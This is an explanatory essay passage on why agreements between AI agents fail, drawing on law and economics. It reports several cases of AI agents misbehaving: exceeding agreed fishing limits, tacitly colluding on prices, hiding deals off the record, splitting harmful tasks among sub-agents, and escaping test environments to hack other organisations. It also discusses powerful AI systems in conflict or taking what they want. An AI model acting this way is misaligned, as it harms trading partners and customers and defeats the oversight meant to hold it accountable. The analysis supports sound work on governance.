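Huang and colleagues let language models rewrite their agreements every month. In their simulation, GovSimContract, five agents fish from a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. After each agent chooses its catch, the remaining stock doubles in one version of the simulation and grows by a random factor between 1.5 and 2.5 in the other. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it cannot recover.

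When the stock doubles each month, the best steady catch is 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, because the 50 tons left in the lake grow back to 100. This gives 600 tons over a full 12-month game. Leaving more than 50 tons is wasteful because the stock cannot exceed 100.

The researchers used the same three conditions as in their hidden-effort experiment: no contract, an unenforced written contract and a contract in code. This time, agents without a contract could still talk after each month's fishing, and the rules agents could adopt included catch limits and temporary exclusion.

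The groups had up to ten speaking turns a month. A rule needed three of the five votes, and it stayed in force until a majority replaced it. Unlike in a renegotiation between two firms, a majority could change the rule without everyone's consent.

The researchers also varied how many of the five agents received a prosocial prompt instead of a selfish one, from none to all. They tested the same five models as before and ran every combination five times, for a total of 900 games.

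The prompts had a much larger effect than the contracts. Averaged over the contract conditions, groups of prosocial agents caught about 120 tons more than groups of selfish agents, and their fish stock lasted about four months longer. When growth was random, the difference in catch was 109 tons. Unenforced written contracts added about 30 tons, whether growth was fixed or random. Contracts in code reduced the total catch by about 28 tons when the stock always doubled, and made no clear difference when growth was random.

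Enforcement failed to raise catches partly because the agents wrote limits that were too strict. In runs with selfish agents and steady growth, contracts in code extended the lake's average survival from 6.2 to 8.3 months. The total catch is better evidence that the contracts were inefficient than the efficiency score Huang and colleagues report, which fell from 0.84 to 0.65. That score is misleading because it compares the catch with what the group could have taken sustainably from the fish in the lake at the time. Five agents that caught all 100 tons in the first month would get a perfect score, because an empty lake adds nothing to the target in later months.

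The agents also rarely corrected their mistakes. In games where the contract written in code was demonstrably inefficient, they renegotiated in only 12.2 per cent of the inefficient rounds. Some groups adopted emergency limits to save the lake and kept them after the stock had recovered. Huang and colleagues compare this to studies of people who continue a habit after the danger that prompted it has passed.

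For example, a group of Grok 4.1 Fast agents, three of them prosocial, had 70 tons of fish in the lake and agreed that each would catch exactly 6 tons in the coming month. They planned to raise this to 10 tons each once the lake was full, but the program fixed each agent's catch at 6 tons every month until the group replaced it. If they didn't replace it, the lake would be full after two months, and they would then catch 30 tons a month in total instead of 50. The rule also allowed too much fishing at the start. Catching 4 tons each in the first month would have refilled the lake after one month and allowed a total catch of 70 tons over the two months, compared with 60 under the rule.

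Prosocial agents also made such errors. In five games with random growth and contracts written as code, groups of prosocial GPT-4o agents never let the fish stock collapse. In two games, they fished cautiously enough for the stock to recover fully even at the lowest growth rate, which allows a catch of about 33 tons a month. In the other three, they caught only about 1 ton each per month.

Selfish agents, by contrast, tried to catch more than the rules allowed in 28.2 per cent of rounds under contracts in code and 38.7 per cent under unenforced ones. In a separate test, selfish Grok agents had a limit of 3 tons each that the group could not change. They exceeded it in 51.3 per cent of decisions when they expected enforcement and 84.7 per cent when they did not. The lake could sustain 10 tons each, so some of them may have been reacting to a needlessly strict limit.

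The advantage of prosocial prompts also depends on which other agents are fishing. Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can cause the lake's fish stock to collapse while catching more than the others.

The experiment did not measure how often agents cancelled penalties after a breach, so it does not test the danger in the deposit example. It does show that agents can also fail by revising too little, which needs a different remedy from revising too readily. An expiry date on the six-ton rule would have made the Grok agents vote again after a month. A contract between the two firms could let them change their obligations for future weeks but not the penalties for past ones. They could then drop the forecast for a recalled product, but they could not cancel the penalty for last week's careless forecast unless they offset it with a second contract.

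## Agents that leave, change identity or deal off the record

After an injured party proves a breach, the enforcer still has to collect the penalty, but the offender may be unable to pay or may have disappeared. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating these two problems, which legal economists had tended to treat as one. The distinction matters when setting a fine, because doubling the fine makes up for finding only half of all offenders but achieves nothing if the offenders have no money.

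### Fines larger than the offender can pay

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay a court's judgment against it in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a party treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. Someone who owns $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one.

In the forecast example, a careless forecast gains the sender 1, and the fine is 1.5. Suppose the enforcer can collect at most 0.8 from the sender. A defector then keeps 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, more than the 2 it would get by cooperating, and raising the fine to 15 would not change that. No fine can deter an agent that has less than 1 at stake. Unreliable enforcement raises this threshold, to 1.25 if the enforcer proves the breach and collects in four cases out of five.

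The wording of the contract also affects how much an agent must have at stake. If the contract fines every badly wrong forecast, as in the earlier example, the fine has to exceed 2.5, so the sender needs more than that at stake. If the contract fines a badly wrong forecast only when the sender was careless, 1.67 is enough, because a careful sender never pays and a careless one pays in the 60 per cent of weeks when its forecast is badly wrong. Shavell found the same advantage in negligence rules, which hold people liable only if they failed to take proper care. But the injured party then has to prove carelessness as well as the error.

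Having little to lose also encourages parties to take on risks they should avoid altogether. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage. Similarly, a company could give an agent a small balance and let it make promises worth far more.

### Returning under a new name

An agent with plenty of money can still escape a fine if nobody can connect it with the breach. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people can easily change their names online. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma, with each payoff 1 lower than in the forecast example. Some players leave after each round and new ones replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old player with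 a new name.

If players have to keep their names, they can all cooperate in equilibrium by trusting newcomers and defecting for one round against anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. This rule fails if players can change names freely, because a player can defect, register again and receive a newcomer's trust.

Charging an entry cost for new names can restore deterrence when agents can change identity. Suppose an agent values next week's payoffs at 0.9 times this week's, a discount factor of 0.9. If it defects, it gains 1 this week, but next week it has to pay an entry cost *F* for a new name, after which other agents trust it again. That cost is worth 0.9*F* this week, so the agent has no net gain from defecting if 0.9*F* is at least 1. The entry cost therefore has to be at least 1 divided by the discount factor, or about 1.11.

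Honest newcomers have to pay this fee too. Each exchange of careful forecasts leaves a firm 1 better off than no exchange. A firm that needs only one exchange would lose 0.11 by joining, so it stays away. A firm that expects one exchange this week and another next week gains 1.9 before the fee, so it joins.

Friedman and Resnick point out that differences in wealth make the problem worse. In one of their examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and rich players mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor players do. By the reasoning above, a fee would have to be about 111 to deter the rich players, but a poor player gains only 10 from its whole stay. The platform could share the fees among its existing members, but this would give members a reason to stay after losing interest, and those who stayed briefly would still lose money.

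Worse treatment at first can serve the same purpose as an entry fee. In Friedman and Resnick's main equilibrium, newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to defect against newcomers about 58 per cent of the time, which leaves a newcomer 1.11 worse off on average than an established player in the same round. This figure matches the entry fee because the 90 per cent chance of staying another round has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9.

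Unlike a fee, this treatment destroys some of the value, because the newcomer loses 2 each time and the established player gains only 1. The loss is small, about half a unit per player over a whole stay, but Friedman and Resnick proved that it is practically unavoidable. In a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium with free name changes can produce significantly more cooperation. The players could threaten to defect forever after any defection, but then one mistake would end all cooperation.

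### Why copying makes this harder

A person who changes names is still the same person and can run only a limited number of schemes at once. But an AI agent's principal can stop the agent, start an identical copy under a new name and lose almost nothing. Banning the old agent then punishes nobody unless the principal also loses money or access.

Copies and parallel work also increase what an agent can gain by defecting under one identity. If an agent makes 50 deals in the same week and defects in all of them before anyone reports it, it gains 50, so the entry fee would have to be about 56 instead of 1.11. A platform could keep the fee low by limiting how many deals a new agent may have open. A principal could get around the limit by registering 50 agents, but would then have to pay a fee for each one.

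Chan and colleagues describe Sybil attacks, in which someone uses many false identities to undermine a system. They cite a fraudster who made millions of dollars from Spotify by streaming synthetic music through many fake accounts. They also note that an agent could divide a harmful task among sub-agents that each do only part of it. An ID that links sub-agents to the agent that created them would let an investigator connect the parts.

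Principals and model providers usually outlast agents. If a platform keeps its records under the principal's name, a restarted agent inherits its predecessor's history. Records under the model's name would be less useful, because one user's defection would count against honest users of the same model. The provider can still help by closing the offender's account.

A principal can also be disposable, because anyone can set up a company with hardly any money and have it run the agent. Shavell noted in 1986 that US states typically required no minimum capital to form a company. Tracing an agent to a registered company therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can pay.

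### Deposits, verified identity and the principal's liability

With a deposit, the enforcer doesn't need to know who runs the agent, because it already has the money. Suppose the platform in the forecast exchange returns the deposit a week later if the agent cooperated. The agent values the deposit at 0.9 times its amount, so the deposit has to be at least 1.11, the same as the entry fee. But an honest firm that wants only one exchange gets its deposit back and loses only 0.11 by waiting a week, so it still gains 0.89 and joins.

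If a firm stays forever, the deposit costs as much as the fee, since 0.11 a week adds up to 1.11 at this discount factor. The deposit must increase with the number of open deals, and it works only if somebody can prove a breach. Friedman and Resnick observe that an entry fee, by contrast, requires no authority to decide who has misbehaved.

Some honest firms can't raise the deposit. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analysed a related rule that people must own a certain amount before taking part in a risky activity. The rule keeps out people who would cause more harm than good, but also some poor people whose activity would be worthwhile. Shavell proved that the best minimum is always below the full possible harm. People whose assets fall just short of that amount already have nearly the right incentives, so excluding them does more harm than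 good.

Verified identity makes it harder to escape a bad record. Friedman and Resnick proposed that a trusted intermediary give each person a single identifier for each online community. People could still take part under other names, but others would distrust them. The intermediary would not need to know which identifier belonged to whom. In their analogy, a person puts a letter with a new identifier into an envelope lined with carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. Encryption can do the same electronically.

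With such identifiers, full cooperation is again an equilibrium, apart from occasional mistakes, and nobody has to pay an entry fee. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to count principals instead of agents, which is difficult if one person can own many companies. Chan and colleagues add that criminals can steal IDs and could use leaked activity logs to find agents worth attacking. Linking agents to real names could also discourage whistleblowers, even if only authorised parties can see the names.

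Liability puts more at risk than a deposit does, because a claimant can pursue all of the principal's assets. But if the principal is a company with no assets, there may be nothing to collect. Shavell suggested extending liability to other parties that have assets of their own and some control over the offender. A model provider usually has the money, but it has less control over what a particular user tells the model to promise than over what the model can do.

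Hadfield and Koh also point out that few legal systems hold people liable for conduct they could neither foresee nor prevent, and that the usual rules for human agents limit the principal's liability to acts within the agent's authority. These rules are hard to apply to an agent told only to make a million dollars. They also discuss giving agents legal personhood and assets that a court could seize. Such an agent could lose only what it held, so its assets would work much like a deposit and would have to be just as large.

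Compulsory insurance can make a principal pay for more of the risk in advance. Shavell considers a person with 100,000 dollars who has a 1 per cent chance of causing a million dollars of harm. Without insurance, this person would pay 1,000 dollars on average, while compulsory cover of 500,000 dollars would cost 5,000. If the insurer can see how careful the person is, it can charge less for greater care. If it cannot, insurance makes people less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Insurers of AI agents would have the same difficulty observing effort as the agents' trading partners do.

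### Agreements outside the ledger

An agent may also stay, keep its identity and pay every fine, but make its most important agreement off the record, where the enforcing system cannot detect it.

Suppose the grocery chain asks two food producers to bid for a contract to supply a product that costs 6 to make and is worth 10 to the chain. If the producers compete, the price should fall to slightly above 6. Instead, their agents use another service to agree that one will bid 9 and the other 9.50. The winner will then pay the loser 1.5, so each producer earns 1.5. The chain's ledger contains both bids, the contract, the delivery and the chain's payment. These entries are all authentic, and each party did what its contract required. An auditor finds no error because the agents' conversation and the payment of 1.5 are not in the ledger.

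A longer ledger won't reveal off-the-record deals if it covers the same channels. Platforms could require agents to use monitored channels, but Chan and colleagues warn that such monitoring misses whatever agents do elsewhere. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility that agents could cheat in ways humans cannot detect.

No court will enforce a secret agreement, so the producer that promised to bid 9.50 could bid 8.90 instead, win the contract and earn 2.9. The two producers therefore face a social dilemma of their own, and their agreement might well collapse in a single auction. It is more stable if they expect to meet in many auctions.

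### Collusion without messages

Sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that language models sometimes do this. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes and reuses their design, in which two agents repeatedly set prices for competing products. After each round, each agent sees the market history and writes down plans and insights for its own later use. The agents cannot send each other messages, so they can influence each other only through their prices.

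*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) measured how far prices in such markets rise above the single-round equilibrium. "Patient" agents give weight to future profits, while "myopic" ones consider only the current round.

| Sellers | Price above the one-round equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2 patient agents | about 22% |
| 1 patient and 1 myopic agent | 10% |
| 3 patient agents | 36% |
| 4 patient agents | 11% |
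| 5 patient agents | 3% |

The two patient agents explained their prices as a way to avoid a price war. Collusion took longer to develop as the number of sellers grew, although three sellers eventually charged higher prices than two did. When a language model competed with a Q-learning agent, a simpler program that learns by trial and error, the two never settled on high prices. The Q-learning agent could not interpret the language model's price signals.

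A mixture of different language models may not offer the same protection. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) used language models as both buyers and sellers, and let the sellers talk to each other. Most of the work used GPT-4.1, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet for comparison. Groups of sellers that used different models were not always less prone to collusion than groups that used the same one.

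A regulator might respond to collusion by ordering a company to replace its agent. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested this in a small pilot with the model GPT-6-Luna. Two sellers set prices for 30 rounds in each of five markets. The one-round equilibrium price was $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged $1.93. The researchers counted a market as collusive once both prices had been between $1.70 and about $2.32 in two rounds. Three markets met this test. They then ran each market for ten more rounds in three different ways, starting from the same point each time.

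| What happened to the agents | Rounds with both prices in the collusive range |
|---|---|
| Both stayed | 30 of 30 |
| A fresh agent replaced one | 9 of 30 |
| Fresh agents replaced both | 1 of 30 |

Replacing the agents ended the pattern but did not help the customers. The new agents started near the highest price they had been told about, which was above the monopoly price. Such prices reduce the sellers' own profits, so high prices alone do not prove that sellers are coordinating. The pilot had only three collusive markets and ten further rounds, so it does not show whether the new agents would have colluded too.

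*Sticky Collusion* raises a similar problem with the double auction used in its second pilot. Each seller has only one lot to sell per hour, so it gains nothing by undercutting the others. Once prices have risen, they can stay above the competitive level without a continuing agreement, so high prices there are weaker evidence of one than in the two-seller market.

These experiments use simulated customers and simple markets, but Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence of higher prices at German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms in 2017. In the two-seller games, a ledger of every price and message would contain no agreement, because the sellers never made one. Publishing prices quickly might help them collude, since each seller would notice sooner when the other undercut it. More sellers, or sellers whose programs work differently, may therefore reduce this kind of collusion more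 than better records would.

### Erased and invented histories

Reputation systems are also weaker if agents can change their own records. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) studies a large population in which players meet new partners every round and see only each other's records. Before each meeting, players in one version of the model can erase entries from their own records, such as bad reviews that a seller has paid customers to withdraw. In the other version, they can add entries, such as fake good reviews.

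Pei proved that players who expect to stay long enough will almost never cooperate if they can erase entries. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A player can always keep its current record by erasing the newest entry. Its prospects, measured as its expected average payoff from then on, therefore never get worse over time.
2. Cooperating costs something now, so a player will do it only if it improves those prospects.
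3. The prospects cannot improve forever, because no average can exceed the highest payoff in the game.
4. A player therefore cooperates only a limited number of times, and these make up a tiny share of a very long stay.

In the forecast example, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 in that round. If the agent's discount factor, which includes the risk that it has to leave, is 0.9, each act of cooperation has to raise its expected average payoff by at least 0.11. That average must lie between 1, which the agent can secure by always defecting, and 3. It can therefore rise by at most 2 in total, enough for about 18 acts of cooperation. An agent that stays for 1,000 rounds on average would cooperate in less than 2 per cent of them.

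This bound is strict only if agents stay much longer than they plan ahead. A more patient agent needs a smaller reward for each act of cooperation, so it may cooperate more often. But in an earlier version of the paper, Pei (2024) proved a result that holds however patient agents are and however long they stay. It applies when defecting gains no more against a cooperator than against a defector, as in the forecast example, where it gains 1 either way. If agents can erase entries and each record depends only on its owner's conduct, they never cooperate in any equilibrium that survives small private differences in payoffs.

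Adding false entries has a similar effect if the original records contain mistakes. A player could invent today whatever record it expects to have later, so its prospects never improve. Its only remaining reason to cooperate is that defecting could worsen its prospects, but when records are unreliable, cooperators' prospects sometimes worsen too. If the records are accurate and nobody can erase them, cooperation can survive false praise, because players can refuse to cooperate with anyone who has a defection on record, however many good reviews it has added.

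Records can also mislead even when every entry is accurate. One principal could register two agents and have them exchange a hundred careful forecasts with each other. The ledger would correctly show a hundred kept promises, but they would not be evidence of how either agent treats strangers.

Pei's results about erasing do not cover records that show when each entry arrived or how many dealings left no entry. With such records, an agent with 500 exchanges and only 20 reviews would look suspicious, and an old record of good behaviour would lose its value unless the agent kept adding to it. Pei therefore suggests that platforms show only ratings from a recent period, such as the last six months. Showing a fixed number of the latest reviews would not work, because an agent could keep the same reviews on display by erasing every new one.

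## Parties too powerful to be punished

A powerful party has plenty to lose, unlike many agents that escape punishment by leaving, but the enforcer may be unable or unwilling to punish it effectively, for one of three reasons. The party may be rich enough to pay the largest available penalty and still profit from the breach. The enforcer may depend on the party for money or services. Or the party may control the enforcement system and can undo rulings it dislikes.

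### Penalties that a large firm can absorb

If the grocery chain could earn an extra 10 one week by moving its analysts to other work and sending the producer a careless forecast, the agreed fine of 1.5 would not stop it.

Paying to break a promise is sometimes harmless. The careless forecast costs the producer 2, so a fine of 2 paid to the producer would cover its loss, and the chain would still be 8 better off. It becomes harmful when something, such as a legal cap, keeps the payment below the damage.

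Two laws on AI developers show how low legislators have been willing to cap penalties. The laws impose safety duties on companies. They don't bind AI agents or cover agreements between them, so neither law would punish an agent for a careless forecast.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum therefore sets the limit only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

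New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to report a safety incident and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, so anyone else harmed by a violation would have to rely on other law. An earlier text, which Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026) reproduces, set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million.

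The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* defines a large developer as a person, company or other non-governmental group that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty for a first violation, $1 million, is therefore less than 0.2 per cent of that combined revenue. Under the same section, a risk is catastrophic if it could cause more than $1 billion of damage in one incident, which is a thousand times the maximum penalty.

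Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published enough about its finances for a concrete comparison. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, and *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (ABC News, 2026) gives $17 billion for the third quarter, or about $185 million a day.

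| Largest possible fine for Anthropic | Amount | Time to earn it at the third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| EU, based on 2025 revenue | about $138 million | 18 hours |
| EU, based on the first nine months of 2026 | about $1 billion | 5 days |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, each later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |

The difference between the first two rows comes from using the previous year's turnover, which favours a company that is growing fast.

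The right-hand column understates how much the fines would hurt, because it compares them with revenue rather than profit. A better comparison is with what a company might gain from a violation. Nolan reports that Anthropic was aiming for a stock-market value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. If breaking a rule let a company of that size release a model early and raised its value by 1 per cent, the gain would be at least $15 billion. Even a certain fine of $1 billion would not deter that violation. If the company expected to pay the fine only one time in four, it would deter only violations that gained the company up to $250 million.

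A provider can also gain a lot by ignoring misuse. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. Serving such customers does not in itself breach the AI Act, but the share is about twice the Act's 3 per cent limit. The estimate gives a rough idea of how much revenue can depend on how closely a provider checks its users.

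Besides being fined, a company that commits a violation may lose customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators, and it can face lawsuits under other laws. These consequences probably deter large developers more than New York's fines do, but they depend on the violation becoming public.

The EU may soon test its powers over AI companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. Legal experts doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research.

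Exclusion from a market can cost a large firm far more than a capped fine. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But under Article 101, the fine for ignoring such a request has the same 3 per cent limit. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which could keep growing while a company disobeyed, but sets no amount.

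New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). Hadfield and Koh suggest a digital version of occupational licensing, under which some agents could trade only on approved platforms. Exclusion works if the platform can block access itself, but if it depends on the excluded party's obedience, the enforcer still needs a penalty for disobedience.

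### Enforcers that depend on the offender

An enforcer with a large enough penalty may still be reluctant to use it. Imagine an arbitration platform that earns 100 a year in fees, 40 of them from the grocery chain. The producer brings a valid claim for 5, and the chain threatens to take its business elsewhere if it loses. Ruling for the producer could therefore cost the platform 40 a year. If the platform rules for the chain instead, its other clients might stop trusting it and leave, but they pay 60 in total, so it would lose more than 40 only if over two thirds of that business left. The other clients may also never learn what happened.

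The companies best placed to discipline an AI developer can have a conflict of interest. A cloud company could stop selling a developer's model or refuse to run it, which would hurt the developer more than most fines. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But according to Dina, Anthropic has committed to spend $111.1 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over seven to ten years. A cloud company that cut Anthropic off would risk some of its own income. Governments face a similar problem if they order the withdrawal of a model that hospitals and businesses rely on.

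Economists have studied an extreme version of this problem in lending to governments. A country's courts and police depend on its government, so a foreign lender can't count on them to collect the government's debts. Foreign courts can rule against the government, but they can't seize most of its property. Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz argued in 1981 that governments repay anyway because they want to be able to borrow again when times are bad.

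Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?*, showed that this reason may not be enough. Take a country that alternates between good and bad harvests. Under its agreement with its lenders, it pays them 12 in every good year and receives 10 in every bad year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the debt is worth about 27 to the lenders. The country can do better by defaulting in a good year:

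1. It keeps the 12 that it owes and deposits it in a foreign bank.
2. A year later the deposit has grown to 12.6. The harvest is bad, so the country withdraws 10, the same amount the lenders would have paid. It has 2.6 left.
3. The 2.6 grows to 2.73 by the next good year. The country deposits another 12 and has 14.73, more than it had at the same point in the previous cycle.

The country can now insure itself against bad harvests as well as before and has money left over, so losing access to loans is no punishment. Lenders can foresee this, so they won't lend unless they have some other way to make the country pay. In the general proof, the country defaults when its debt is at its highest relative to the value of its future income. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that loans to governments must rest on legal rights or direct penalties, such as interference with the country's trade.

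Bulow and Rogoff assume that the foreign bank will return the deposit, although nobody can make the country keep its own promises. In the main reply, *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (2000), Kenneth Kletzer and Brian Wright analysed a world in which banks can't commit themselves either. A bank that holds the 12 may then keep it instead of paying out 10, and a country that has just cheated its lenders has no safe place for its savings. Losing its original lenders therefore hurts the country again, so repaying them can be in its interest. In practice, courts in major financial centres do protect deposits, but they may also let creditors seize them.

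Excluding AI agents from a platform likewise threatens only a principal that cannot get the same service elsewhere. The stronger player in CT-Bench could reach its goal alone, so it stood to lose little without a partner. A large company that can move its agents to another platform, or build one, also has little to lose from exclusion, like the country with a safe foreign bank.

An enforcer gains leverage if payments have to pass through its territory. In 2012 a New York court barred Argentina from paying bondholders who had accepted reduced terms unless it also paid those who had refused them. The court could seize little of Argentina's property, but the money for many of the bonds went through banks that obeyed its orders. Argentina defaulted in 2014 instead of complying, and settled with the main holdouts in 2016 after a change of government. So an enforcer that controls shared infrastructure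 can press even a state to settle, though in this case it took years.

### Control of the enforcement system

A party that controls the enforcement system does not need to threaten the enforcer. The best-known example involves smart contracts, which their makers had said no one could interfere with.

In spring 2016, thousands of people invested in The DAO, a fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. They put in about a seventh of all the ether, Ethereum's currency, then in existence. The fund's terms gave the code precedence over any description of it in ordinary language. But the code had a mistake. When a member withdrew money, it sent the ether before reducing the member's recorded balance. On 17 June an attacker used a program that requested another withdrawal each time a payment arrived, before the balance had changed. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth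 roughly $50 million.

The code required the attacker to wait several weeks before spending the money. During that time, Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the network's software with a special rule that moved the fund's ether to a program from which investors could claim refunds. Everyone who ran a computer on the network could choose whether to install the new version. Most did, and the change took effect on 20 July. A minority kept the old version running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the ether.

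The people who ran the network overrode the contract without the attacker's agreement, so this was not a renegotiation. Opponents of the fork objected that a contract is not final if a majority can rewrite it, and that the attacker had only done what the code allowed. Supporters answered that nobody had meant to give the attacker the money, and that a community may correct an obvious mistake. The fork did what a court might have done, but without a hearing or a legal standard for deciding when to intervene.

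The precedent was narrow. In November 2017 another mistake froze more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and a proposal to release the ether failed to win enough support. One difference was that The DAO's losses had affected many more of the people who decided. A small firm that relies on a blockchain contract therefore has some protection against a rival acting alone, but less against a change that most of the network wants. It would have even less protection on a platform that one company owns, especially if that company's agents also trade there.

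Agents might also break into an enforcement program and take control of it. The Airlock, which checks a proof before each of an agent's actions, protects the parties only while the seal around the agent holds. Stanciuc describes incidents in which agents escaped environments meant to contain them, which is a reason for caution.

### Promises that fail when power shifts

If no enforcer has power over the parties, a change in their relative strength can cause a conflict that both would rather avoid. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) developed this argument for states. The argument holds even if neither side is mistaken or hates the other.

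Two parties divide a payoff of 1 in every period. Either can start a conflict. From then on, the winner receives the whole 1 in every period, and the conflict reduces each party's payoff by 0.1 per period. Each now has a 0.5 chance of winning, but from the next period, one party's chance will drop to 0.1 and stay there. Both value a payoff in the next period at 0.9 times the same payoff now, so receiving 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

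If the declining party fights now, it expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period, worth 4 in total. If it waits, it can get at most 1 this period. After that, fighting would bring it 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 per period, so the other party can safely offer it nothing. The declining party therefore fights now, because waiting is worth at most 1 in total.

Conflict leaves both parties worse off than they could be. It is worth 4 to each, while peace would be worth 10 in total. If the rising party kept a promise to give the declining party 0.45 in every period, the declining party would get 4.5 and the rising party 5.5. But once the rising party had grown stronger, it would gain by breaking the promise. An external enforcer that could hold it to 0.45 would prevent the conflict, but by assumption there isn't one.

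The result holds even if the rising party does not take everything. If the two later split the savings from avoiding conflict equally, the declining party would get 0.1 per period, and peace would be worth 1.9 to it, still less than 4. A smaller shift is also enough, as long as the declining party's chance of winning falls in one step from 0.5 to below about 0.43.

However, the parties could stay at peace if the same fall from 0.5 to 0.1 happened more slowly, in eight steps of 0.05. After the first step, fighting would still be worth 3.5 to the declining party, or 3.15 discounted to today. The rising party could make up the difference by giving it 0.85 today. Similar but progressively smaller payments would work at every later step. The declining party would end with nothing, but it would already have received its 4 through the earlier payments.

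The model shows that two well-informed parties may fight because neither can make a binding promise about what it will do when it is stronger. It leaves out much that matters in real conflicts, including uncertainty about who is stronger and the chance that victory does not end the dispute. These factors could make fighting less attractive or cause wars for other reasons.

### Proposals for binding powerful AI systems

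The essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* applies this reasoning to a future with several AI systems more capable than people, where none is dominant and no legal system can control them all. Such systems could fall into conflicts like those between states. Even without fighting, they would keep spending resources on arms races and watching each other, and would miss trades that require trust. AI systems might also advance in sudden jumps, which, judging by the model, are the most dangerous kind of shift.

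One response is to maintain a balance of power by preventing any party from gaining a decisive lead. In the example, if the rising party gave up enough of its new strength that the declining party's chance of winning fell only to 0.44, peace would be worth up to 4.06 to the declining party, slightly more than fighting. The rising party would get 5.94 instead of 4. But the concession has to be hard to reverse, so handing over computer chips might qualify but a promise to leave them idle would not.

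In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that states will deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to it. This turns the preventive attack in Fearon's argument into a deterrent. Deterrence requires states to see how close a rival's project is to dominance and to agree on how close is too close. A hidden project or a sudden advance could leave rivals no time to react, and a mistaken alarm could start the conflict that the threat was meant to prevent.

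Parties can also reduce what each promise puts at risk by exchanging assets gradually. Two systems might swap assets worth 10 to their current owner and 20 to the other system. In a single swap, a system saves 10 by taking the other's assets and sending nothing, so only a deposit above 10 would deter it. If they swap a tenth at a time and stop after any failure, cheating saves 1 at each step, and a deposit slightly above 1 is enough.

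Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein build on a similar idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades, each giving both sides a reason to keep the peace. The proposal needs courts that can bind both sides, and it gives a system little reason to keep trading once it can take what it wants.

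*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that if the stakes grow over time, even a dishonest system will keep its word while they are low, so early honesty proves little. A system that could eliminate its rivals would also expect fewer later dealings in which they could punish it. One commenter replied that the parties could use their early dealings to arrange for important outcomes to be decided through many small interactions instead of a few large ones. But some assets can't be divided this way. For example, a system that reveals how to copy itself can't take the information back after the other side cheats.

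**Shared control of the enforcer.** Several systems could jointly build an arbitrator with much more computing power than any of them has, while each watched to make sure nobody secretly biased it. In the essay's main version, the arbitrator examines a system and reports whether that system intends to keep a promise, but doesn't punish anyone. Parties might accept such a verifier even if they would never accept a ruler.

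The arbitrator would be expensive and would have to keep growing as the others did. The gains from more reliable promises might not cover the cost. It might also fail, since much greater intelligence doesn't guarantee insight into a complicated mind. The essay points out that researchers still struggle to predict the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. A commenter objected that researchers know only how the worm's neurons connect, not how strong the connections are. An AI system could hand over a complete copy of itself. The commenter also thought that advanced systems might find it easier to examine each other's networks than to hide their intentions.

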